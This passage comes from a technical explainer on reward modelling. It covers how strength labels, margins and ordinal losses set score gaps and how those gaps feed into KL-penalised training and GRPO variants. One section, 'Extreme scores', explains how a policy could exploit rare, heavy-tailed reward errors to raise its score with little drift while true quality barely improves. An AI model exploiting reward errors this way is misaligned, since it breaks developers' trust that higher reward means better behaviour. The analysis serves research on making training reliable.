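where N is the number of candidates and F(A) is the share of the source's answers that are no better than A. The gap therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, although the quality of A and B stays the same.

If there are very many possible answers and each is rare, the formula becomes (N − 1) × log(F(A)/F(B)). Suppose A is better than 90% of the source's answers and B is better than 60%, so F(A) = 0.9 and F(B) = 0.6. With two candidates (N = 2), the gap is 0.41, which gives A a 60% chance of beating B. With four candidates the gap is 1.22 and the chance is 77%, and with sixteen they are 6.08 and 99.8%.

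The gap also depends on which model generates the candidates. With a weaker model, the same two answers might be better than 97% and 90% of the candidates, and the gap with four candidates drops from 1.22 to 0.22. Pukdee and colleagues suggest choosing a source that produces many answers whose quality falls between those the reward model most needs to separate. For safety, that would mean many answers that are mediocre but not dangerous.

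Developers usually take the rejected answer from the same set of candidates, either at random or by picking the worst. If the picker makes no mistakes, the better answer wins every time the two are compared, so again only the bounds on the model's scores limit the gap. With such bounds, the learned gaps approach those of the simplest case as N grows.

The experiments measured accuracy, not the size of the gaps. More candidates per pair improved accuracy when there were few pairs. On real prompts, 2,048 pairs with sixteen candidates each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with two. But on synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher with two candidates than with eight. Larger candidate sets produce fewer comparisons between middling answers, so a reward model trained on them may have wider gaps between its scores and still rank answers less accurately.

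### Four ways to use strength labels

Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one answer over another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the most common practice is to discard this information and keep only which answer they preferred, and that no method of using it has become standard.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, describes putting a margin inside the loss:

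loss = −log σ(d − m)

Annotators marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or said they were unsure), and Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these grades. Training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores even after it reaches the margin, because the loss at that point is the same as the loss without a margin for two answers with equal scores.

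Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm, where it acts as a multiplier:

loss = −m × log σ(d)

One approach multiplied each pair's loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Multiplying by 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. The choice of weights is a matter of judgment. *LEARNING ORDINAL PROBABILISTIC REWARD FROM PREFERENCES* includes a comparison model with multipliers of 1, 3 and 10. It follows an earlier reward model for which GPT-4o had graded the strength of each preference. The paper calls these numbers margins, but they multiply the loss.

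Soft labels can represent either an AI judge's confidence or human strength labels. For strength labels, the developer assigns a probability to each grade and uses the soft-label loss given earlier. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades, which correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. This treats strength as if it were how often people choose an answer, so "much better" means that 95% would choose it. The developer doesn't have to measure that percentage, so the gaps reflect the developer's choice of probabilities.

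Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three methods depend on numbers that developers pick by hand, without a model of how people choose a grade. They propose ordinal regression, which learns the boundaries between grades from the data. Like the thresholds in the Rasch model, these boundaries don't have to be evenly spaced. The probability that an annotator gives grade k is

P(grade k) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

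and the loss is −log P(the grade the annotator gave).

Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 2 and 4, and those for preferring the other answer are −0.5, −2 and −4. If the gap d is 1, the model gives a 35% chance to "slightly better", 22% to "better", 5% to "much better", 20% to no preference and 18% to a preference for the other answer. The loss for a "slightly better" label is lowest when the gap is halfway between that grade's thresholds, at 1.25, and for a "better" label it is lowest at 3. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(d − 4), which is the margin loss with a learned threshold in place of m.

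### The same pair under each loss

In the table's main example, an annotator marked one answer "much better" than the other, and the reward model currently scores it 1 point higher. The push is how fast the loss falls as this gap widens, so a larger push means that training widens the gap more strongly. The table also shows what the push would be if the model had scored the better answer 3 points lower or 4 points higher than the other.

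| Loss | Push at gap −3 | Push at gap 1 | Push at gap 4 | Gap at which the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | none |
| Margin 3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.27 | none |
| Multiplier 3 | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 | none |
| Soft label 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 2.94 |
| Ordinal, top threshold 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | none |

At a gap of 1, the margin and the multiplier have almost the same effect. On a badly misjudged pair, the multiplier pushes nearly three times as hard as the margin. Once the order is right, the multiplier soon stops having much effect, while the margin keeps widening a gap that is already large. Only the soft label gives this pair a finite target, and it starts to narrow the gap once the gap passes 2.94.

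The methods also produce different gaps when annotators disagree. Suppose three annotators find A slightly better and one finds B much better, either on the same pair or on four pairs that the model can't distinguish. With the plain loss, all four votes have equal weight, and the gap settles at 1.10 in A's favour. With multipliers, three votes of weight 1 balance one vote of weight 3, so the gap is 0. Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 give a gap of 0.30, and ordinal regression with the thresholds above gives about 0.47.

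The margin loss gives a gap of 1.71, which favours A more than the plain loss does, even though the only strong preference was for B. The gradient from a single pair can't exceed 1 under this loss, so the margin can increase the gradient from the strong vote for B only slightly. It increases the gradients from the three weak votes for A more, because the model already scores A higher and those gradients would otherwise be small.

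### Does strength improve the ranking?

Meta tested the margins on held-out pairs from its own helpfulness data. The table shows how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
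| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Adding a margin produces small gains, which are most visible where the preference was strongest. Even without a margin, the model was right far more often on strong preferences than on weak ones, so it had already learned something about which differences were clear from wins and losses alone.

The margins changed the scores more than the rankings. They pushed scores towards the extremes until the distribution split into two groups, and larger margins had a stronger effect. *Llama 2* recommends work on calibrating rewards because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

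Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin improved results less as the amount of data grew. This may be because a larger dataset contains enough similar pairs for the reward model to learn the size of a gap from win rates. The mix of pairs may also matter. "Negligibly better" pairs have a margin of zero, and their share rose sharply during Llama 2's development as the model's answers improved.

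Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and multiplier losses on the same 6,766 training pairs. They trained each version twice, starting once from a general language model and once from a regression model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The scores are percentages on RewardBench.

| Loss | Starting from a language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
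| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Multiplier | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 without further training, so only the multiplier improved on it. Extrapolating the change in the model's weights past the end of training raised the score again, to 94.1.

RewardBench tests only whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, so these results show that strength labels can help it pick winners, but not that they make the gaps between its scores more accurate. The 1.2-point lead is also uncertain, because the researchers tried three learning rates and several stopping points for each version and reported the highest RewardBench score. The margin model scored 4.1 points higher than the plain one on safety but 3.1 points lower on reasoning.

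Wang and colleagues make two observations that could explain the multiplier's advantage. The first, that it penalises drastic mistakes more heavily, fits the pushes in the table better. The second is that the margin loss is high even for some pairs in the right order, which they suggest could lead training away from correct predictions. For a "much better" pair with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the multiplier. But both losses push that pair in the right direction and about equally hard, so the difference in their values can't be the reason by itself.

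The multiplier doesn't consistently beat the margin either. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller language models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested the six resulting models on two benchmarks. The multiplier beat the margin in five of the six cases on RewardBench, but the margin won in four of the six on RM-Bench. The main version of ordinal regression came first in seven of the twelve comparisons, and each of the other methods came first at least once.

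### Margins without strength labels

Strength labels cost money, so some researchers calculate a margin from the reward model itself. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts it according to the model's confidence in its rewards. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, developed an "act-adaptive" margin for chatbots that play fictional characters. The reward model keeps its ability to generate text, and the margin is

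m = −log P(rejected answer) + log P(chosen answer)

where P is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. If the model finds the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one, the margin is positive and training widens the gap harder. If it finds the rejected answer more likely, the margin is negative and training eases off, on the theory that the human label may be wrong. At a gap of 1, a margin of 2 gives a push of 0.73 and a margin of −2 gives 0.05.

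A plain reward model agreed with human choices 56.5% of the time on whether answers fitted the character's background, and 55.1% of the time on how engaging they were. Adding the adaptive margin raised these figures to 65.0% and 61.5%. With extra training to preserve the model's ability to write in character, they rose to 68.6% and 66.4%.

These figures again measure only direction. The margin also reflects the probabilities the model assigns to the two texts, not how much better people found the chosen answer. As written, the formula adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so a rejected answer can produce a large margin just by being long. The method may work well for reducing the influence of doubtful labels, but it can't correct a reward model's estimates of how much better one answer is.

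### Predicting the strength itself

Afsharrad and colleagues measured how often reward models scored the worse answer higher, and by how much. On RewardBench, a plain model made 433 of these mistakes, with an average score gap of 3.827, while the ordinal model made 282, with an average gap of 0.501. The researchers conclude that the ordinal model is much less confident when it is wrong.

The 87% drop in the average size of mistakes may be mostly a difference in units. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average mistake to 0.501 without changing which answer it prefers in any pair. The largest mistakes differ by a similar ratio, about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, which also fits a difference in units. We can't tell whether the ordinal model's mistakes are small for its own scale without comparing them with its score gaps on the pairs it got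 right, and the published analysis covers only the mistakes. The 35% fall in the number of mistakes doesn't depend on the scale.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if an ordinal model fits every training label, multiplying all its scores and thresholds by the same number greater than one always lowers the loss. They therefore penalise large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small. Without the penalty, the scores of held-out answers kept growing throughout training. With it, preferred answers scored around 0 to 2 and rejected ones around −1 to −2. A gap between two scores can be interpreted relative to the model's thresholds, but its raw size depends partly on how strong a penalty the developer chose, so scales can be expected to differ between models.

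A better test is whether the model can predict the strength label on new pairs. The researchers tried this on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, with seven grades from −3 to 3. For comparison, they froze models trained with the other three losses and fitted thresholds to their score gaps.

| Model | Exact grade, training pairs | Exact grade, held-out pairs | Within one grade, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
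| Ordinal regression | 60.2% | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 29.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 14.7% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Multiplier, thresholds fitted afterwards | 27.2% | 10.9% | 37.1% |

Matching the annotators' grade exactly is hard, since annotators often disagree about strength. But the scale is short and most preferences are mild. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, 22% of pairs average out to no preference and another 33% to a slight one. If the held-out pairs have the same mix, always answering "no preference" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time. The ordinal model clearly beats that baseline, while the other three models do worse.

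A separate calibration step may still work, despite the poor results of the other three. The researchers fitted the thresholds to score gaps on the models' training pairs, where training had already pushed the scores apart, so the thresholds are probably too wide for new pairs. Fitting them to a few hundred new pairs would be a fairer test, and closer to the corrections for AI judges described earlier.

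The study also gives higher figures for the ordinal model, about 55% exact and 85% within one grade. These come from validation data in a different dataset, HelpSteer3, and the researchers also used validation data to choose which version of each model to keep. The lower figures are a safer guide to accuracy on new pairs, though some of the difference may come from the change of dataset.

Finally, the researchers deliberately changed some of the strength labels used in training. The average RewardBench score was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.808 when they moved three quarters of the labels one grade up or down at random, and 0.846 when they moved all of them. Since the score fell and then recovered as they changed more labels, differences of a few points between training runs may be due to chance, including some of the differences between the losses.

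Shifting a label by one grade can turn "slightly better" into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't reverse a preference, so it is not surprising that the ranking held up. Predictions of strength, checked against unaltered validation labels, held up about as well, probably because upward and downward shifts cancel out across many pairs. The researchers describe this as robustness to annotators who consistently overrate or underrate strength, but shifts in random directions don't simulate a consistent bias. When they replaced half the labels with random grades, which can reverse preferences, the RewardBench score fell to 0.757.

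## How do errors in gap size reach the trained model?

Whether errors in gap size do any harm depends on the training method. Some methods use only the order of the scores, so these errors have no effect as long as the evaluator ranks the answers correctly. In others, the size of each gap directly affects the trained model's behaviour, so the errors do too. GRPO, a popular recent method, cancels some errors in gap size but also discards some gaps that the evaluator measured correctly.

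To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, whether developers show the winner to the user or train the model to imitate it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this purpose. But the scores themselves matter if a developer compares them across prompts, for example by keeping the thousand highest-scoring answers in a dataset, because a reward model's zero point can differ from one prompt to the next.

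### Training with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to give each answer. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, answers a prompt, the evaluator scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because every evaluator makes mistakes, developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

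average score − β × drift

where β is the strength of the penalty. Drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its starting probability and averages it over the policy's answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

The ideal policy under this rule has a simple form, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025) give in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*:

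new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's score and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Dividing the formula for answer A by the one for answer B removes Z:

P(A)/P(B) = (starting P(A) / starting P(B)) × exp((rA − rB)/β)

Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect. Doubling all the gaps, however, gives the same policy as halving the penalty weight β, so a uniform stretch acts like a weaker penalty.

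Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the true gap between them is 1, and β is 0.5. The ideal policy gives the better answer 88% of the time. An evaluator that ranks the two answers correctly can still change this figure by misjudging the gap. If it inflates the gap 2.8 times, as the AI judge did with the overall scores for decompiled code, the figure rises to 99.6%. If it halves the gap, the figure falls to 73%.

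Errors in gap size can matter even more when the starting model rarely gives the better answer. If it gives that answer 1% of the time, training with the correct gap raises the rate to 7%, compared with 73% for the inflated gap and 3% for the halved gap.

A uniform stretch is easy to fix, because multiplying β by 2.8 cancels it exactly. Developers may not need to know the factor. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that some developers adjust β during training to keep the drift near a target. This would offset much of a uniform stretch automatically.

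No choice of β can fix gaps that are wrong relative to one another. Suppose the true gap is 0.1 between answers with and without a typo, and 2 between a safe and a dangerous drug dose. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer in each pair and β is 0.5, the ideal policy avoids the typo 55% of the time and the dangerous dose 98% of the time. If an evaluator scores both gaps as 1, the trained policy avoids each of them 88% of the time, so it gives the dangerous dose in 12% of its answers instead of 2%. Halving β raises both rates to 98%, which restores the safe dose but also makes the policy drift further from the starting model to avoid a typo that hardly matters.

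These figures describe an ideal end point, where training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. Real training stops earlier, and changing the model's answers to one prompt affects its answers to others.

### GRPO and relative gaps

The Chinese company DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train its R1 reasoning model. Developers often use GRPO with rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it also works with graded scores. The last phase of R1's training added scores from preference models for helpfulness and safety, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

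GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely (*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, 2026). Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to every score, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any uniform scaling. An evaluator that inflates every gap by a factor of 2.8 therefore has the same effect on training as an accurate one.

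With two answers in the group, the division cancels everything except the direction. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, whether the gap is 0.01 or 50. Vojnovic and Yun calculated where training settles when a prompt has only two possible answers and the same one always scores higher. If the answers start out equally likely and β is 0.5, their formulas put the better answer at 81% for groups of two and at 95% for very large groups, regardless of the gap. With β at 0.04, the default in a widely used training library when they wrote, the figure for groups of two is 98%. (We can't compare these percentages directly with the 88% above, because GRPO weighs β against standardised scores and uses a different measure of drift. The formulas also ignore clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the policy.)

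With three or more answers, the relative sizes of the gaps affect training. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so training doesn't push the middle answer up or down. If the evaluator exaggerates the top gap and gives scores of 1, 2 and 10, the advantages become −0.83, −0.58 and 1.41, and training pushes the middle answer down even though the order is the same.

GRPO also discards correct information about which prompts matter most. Even if the evaluator measures the typo and the drug dose perfectly, groups of two give both the same push. Vojnovic and Yun describe this as a change in the penalty. In very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so the penalty is weakest on the prompts where the scores differ least.

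Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores can magnify noise when the scores are close together, as those of many AI judges are. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight score 0.85 and one scores 0.86. That answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, even if the extra 0.01 is noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when scores were noisy and close together. It made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, where the scores contained no noise.

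In larger groups, the division can also change where training ends. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that include a bonus for varied answers. With these rewards, the division moved the predicted end point by up to 0.19, and trained policies with nine billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

### Removing the division, or the gaps

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. This variant of GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They argue that dividing gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

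Without the division, large gaps count for more than small ones. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 0.85 and 0.86, and two answers to another score 0.2 and 0.9. GRPO gives advantages of ±1 on both prompts. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, gives ±0.005 on the first and ±0.35 on the second, which is 70 times as large. This is an improvement if the evaluator's gaps are accurate. If they aren't, errors in gap size that GRPO would have cancelled affect training. Vojnovic and Yun show that removing the division makes the reward part of the objective match that of ordinary penalised training. They also show that if the way GRPO measures drift is corrected as well, the ideal policy is of the same kind as in ordinary penalised training.

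Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer has the same score. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that the three methods differ in how they treat the group's standard deviation. They prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update. A tied group produces no update under any of the three methods, so when a judge gives a group of different answers the same score of 0.85, the policy can't learn from their differences.

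*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) discards the gaps and keeps only the order of the answers. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models, because they learn from comparisons, are better at ordering answers than at measuring the gaps between them. Their method ranks the answers in each group, gives the best one an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. Scores of 1, 2 and 10 therefore become −2, 0 and 2, as do scores of 1, 2 and 3.

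The GOPO paper compares GOPO with GRPO on three sizes of Qwen3 model, using GPT-5 to judge the trained models' answers on summarisation and chat. At matched training steps, GOPO's answers won between 46% and 62% of the comparisons, and usually more than half. GOPO also reached GRPO's best reward score on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. But GOPO's evenly spaced advantages are larger on average than GRPO's. For the groups of eight used in training, the paper's theory implies updates about 31% larger at the same learning rate. Some of the extra speed may therefore come from larger updates and not from ignoring unreliable gaps. A comparison that matched the size of the updates would separate the two explanations.

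The table shows how each method responds to an evaluator that keeps the answers in the right order but distorts the gaps.

| Distortion | Best of several answers, or ranks | GRPO | Penalised training, or GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant added to one prompt's scores | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| All gaps tripled | No effect | No effect | Same as a penalty one third as strong |
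| All gaps tripled on one prompt only | No effect | No effect | Stronger push on that prompt |
| One of several gaps tripled within a prompt | No effect | Changes the push on each answer, sometimes its direction | Changes the push on each answer, sometimes its direction |

### When added scores reverse the verdict

Even methods that use only the order of the answers can go wrong when the score is a sum of several criteria. Suppose answer A is better than B by 2 points on correctness, and B is better than A by 1 point on style. A wins by 1 point overall. If the evaluator triples the style gap, B wins by 1 point. The evaluator still prefers the right answer on each criterion, but its total ranks B above A. If it tripled both gaps, A would still win, by 3 points.

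GRPO's division can't correct this reversal, because it comes after the scores have been added. *MO-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* (2026) therefore standardise each criterion's scores within the group before adding them. Tripling the style gap then has no effect. But this also removes the true difference in size between the correctness and style gaps. In a group of two, A gets +1 for correctness and −1 for style, and B gets the opposite, so they tie even if the evaluator measured both gaps perfectly. To make A win, the developer has to give correctness a larger weight, and that weight is the same on every prompt.

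Standardising each criterion separately preserves some differences that GRPO loses. Suppose an answer passes two tests and its rival passes neither. In a group of two, GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of 1, the same as if it had passed only one test. Adding separately standardised scores gives it 2 for passing both tests and 1 for passing only one. *GDPO* reports that this method produces more distinct advantage values than GRPO, with or without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that the standard deviation of a total score depends on the correlations between its criteria, and that criteria with larger scales influence it more.

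Lowering the weight of an exaggerated criterion doesn't always help either. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes AI agents that received a small bonus at each step for good predictions. Training collapsed, and changing the bonus's weight over a tenfold range made no difference. The bonus supplied most of the variation within each group, so GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancelled its weight.

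A similar reversal can happen across prompts when one habit affects many answers. Suppose a chattier style improves nine answers by 0.2 points each but adds a dangerous mistake worth 3 points to a tenth. The habit's net effect is −1.2 points. An evaluator that compresses the serious end of its scale might score the mistake at only 1.5 points, which would give the habit a net score of +0.3. Training would then encourage the habit, even though the evaluator preferred the right answer on all ten prompts. GRPO with groups of two could encourage it even if the evaluator scored the mistake correctly, because all ten prompts would push equally hard and nine of them would favour the habit.

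### Extreme scores

Some errors in size are so large that a penalty for drift does little to limit their effect. Kwa and colleagues treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error, and ask how often extreme scores occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows. They prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an average score as high as you like while its drift is as small as you like.

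A policy can exploit rare, enormous scores with little drift only when the scores have a heavy tail. For example, suppose the chance that the starting model's answer scores above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A policy that gives such answers a fraction 10/t of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises its average score by at least 10 points. The drift is about 0.15 if t is 1,000 and about 0.0003 if t is a million. With a light tail, where the chance of scoring above t is exp(−t), the same strategy requires a drift of about 10 in both cases.

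This can happen even when the evaluator ranks every answer correctly. If true quality has a light tail and the evaluator reports its exponential, the order of the answers stays the same but the scores have the heavy tail in the example. At a t of 1,000, the policy's true quality rises by only about 0.07 points, and at a t of a million by about 0.0001. The policy occasionally gives a brilliant answer and is otherwise unchanged, although its average score has risen by more than 10 points.

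The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the drift will both grow, in which case true quality may also improve. They also prove that weakening the penalty can raise the ideal policy's quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has a light tail but no upper limit.

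The independence assumption is strong, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. Without it, selecting for high scores can fail to improve quality even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, quality follows a normal distribution, and the evaluator makes errors only on middling answers. Those errors vary more than quality does, so the highest scores go to middling answers that the evaluator overrates, and selecting for higher and higher scores eventually yields answers of average quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind explains an earlier finding that true quality falls when training pushes a reward model's score too high.

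They tested two reward models for heavy tails, using random text and answers from a Llama chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Replacing 1% of answers with the highest-scoring text they found would have added about 13 units of drift and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, so the text wasn't worth exploiting. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and other reward models may behave differently.

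Limiting the scores prevents this problem. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't give a million, and in GRPO no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. One extreme score still distorts its group, because the other seven answers all get an advantage near −0.38 and the differences between them almost disappear. Limits also hide real differences in importance. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with a capped reward, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, a scale from 1 to 10 can't show that recommending a fatal dose is a thousand times worse than a typo.

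### Gaps too small to learn from

Gaps that are too small instead make the policy learn slowly. Razin and colleagues use reward variance to measure how well a reward model separates answers. This is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score for that prompt, with each answer weighted by how likely the policy is to give it. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still have a variance close to zero if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

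They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold. The same holds for true quality. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact calculation of the average effect of each update, whereas real training estimates that effect from samples. Some of their other results, including a proof that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily slowly compared with a very inaccurate one, also assume that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

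A uniform stretch changes the variance too, so multiplying every score by 3 multiplies the variance by 9. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them. After that adjustment, a low variance means that a reward model separates the policy's likely answers poorly, not just that its scores are on a smaller scale.

In their main experiment, they used the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for true quality and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave an evaluator with perfect directional accuracy but small gaps. The table shows some of the evaluators they used to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Accuracy is measured on pairs of the starting model's own answers.

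| Evaluator | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on its own answers, half on other answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on other answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed evaluator raised true quality (as measured by ArmoRM) much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the imitations worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass, improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed evaluator, which has perfect accuracy but tiny gaps by design. With so few evaluators, the exact correlations don't mean much, but the compressed evaluator shows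 that small gaps can slow training even when every ranking is right.

GRPO's division should remove some of this disadvantage, because it enlarges small gaps within each group. But it enlarges noise by the same factor, so it helps only if the small gaps are accurate.

Wide gaps between scores aren't enough to ensure better answers either. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on several language models. Training on the one with the highest variance raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise as much. In the main experiment, long training on an imitation made true quality level off sooner than training on ArmoRM did, and could eventually make it fall. Variance also depends on the language model being trained, because a reward model may separate one model's likely answers well but give nearly equal scores to another's. In their tests,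 the best reward model for improving true quality depended on the starting model.

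## What happens when models are trained on graded preferences?

Models trained on graded preferences often give better answers than models trained on wins and losses, but the reason is rarely clear. The methods usually differ in more than their labels, and the best-controlled experiments give conflicting evidence about how information about preference strength helps. A few experiments change the gaps between scores while keeping the answers in the same order. They show that gap sizes alone can affect a trained model, but none of them uses errors measured in a real AI evaluator.

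### Why wins and losses aren't enough

Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B writes the better cover letter. A hospital and a careers service agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but the hospital prefers model A overall and the careers service prefers model B. If each labels the answers as wins and losses, they produce identical data. Any training method that uses only this data must give both the same model, so at least one of them won't get the model it prefers.

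Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no method limited to wins and losses can always find the model a developer would prefer. More labels of the same kind don't help, because they don't record how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with one on another.

The theorem still allows wins and losses to be enough in many cases, such as when one model is better on every prompt. The proof also assumes that the same comparison always gets the same label. If people choose with some randomness, repeated choices do contain information about the strength of a preference, though extracting it requires the Bradley-Terry assumptions. Grades such as "much better" solve the problem only if they represent the same quality gap on every prompt.

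To see whether training makes such trade-offs in practice, Whitfill and Slocum examined a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for penalised training in reverse to score each answer as β × log(new probability / starting probability). It then applies the usual reward model loss, −log σ(d), where d, the implied gap, is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The average loss fell, but 27 of 100 held-out pairs had a higher loss than at the start. Training had improved some answers at the expense of others, without information about which mattered more.

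### Asking what a better answer is worth

The remedy that Whitfill and Slocum propose is to ask labellers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Money puts every prompt on the same scale, so one $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements. If w is the payment, training minimises

loss = (d − w)²

which gives each pair a target gap. They prove that this leads to the best available model if the payments are accurate, cover every possible pair of answers, and come from someone to whom an extra dollar is always worth the same.

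Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgments. They reported that estimating how much better one option was took only 6% to 10% longer than picking the better one. Some of them scored each improvement against a reference improvement worth 1, which is Stevens's method of magnitude estimation. The researchers divided each labeller's numbers by their standard deviation to put everyone's numbers on a common scale.

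Labellers stated what they would pay for an improvement but did not actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from economics that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. If labellers overstated every payment by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the error. The more serious risk is that they overstate what they would pay for some kinds of improvement more than others, for example by offering too much for polish because no money is at stake. Labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a small shared set, and each training pair had a single labeller, so averaging could not remove individual errors.

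On held-out pairs, the squared error between implied gaps and payments was 56% lower after training on payments than after DPO. This shows that payments are partly predictable, but the comparison favours the method trained to minimise that error. The researchers also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution has thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the model assumes a logistic curve for the noise in a comparison, not for the gaps across thousands of different pairs.

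### Three experiments with payments

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which model they preferred overall. Training could adjust only the mix of the two models, so DPO reduced to a majority vote over the three prompts, and the payment method reduced to adding up the payments on each side. The payment method favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

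The two methods disagreed in just 48 cases. The payment method was right in 44 of them and DPO in 16. These numbers add up to 60 because either choice counted as right when the labeller had no overall preference, which must have happened 12 times. In the remaining 36 cases, the payment method was right 32 times.

This is good evidence that payments contain information that wins and losses lack, since the choice of loss function hardly matters here. It is weaker evidence about training, because no language model had to learn anything. If the same person set the payments and chose between the models, they may have just added up their own numbers. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

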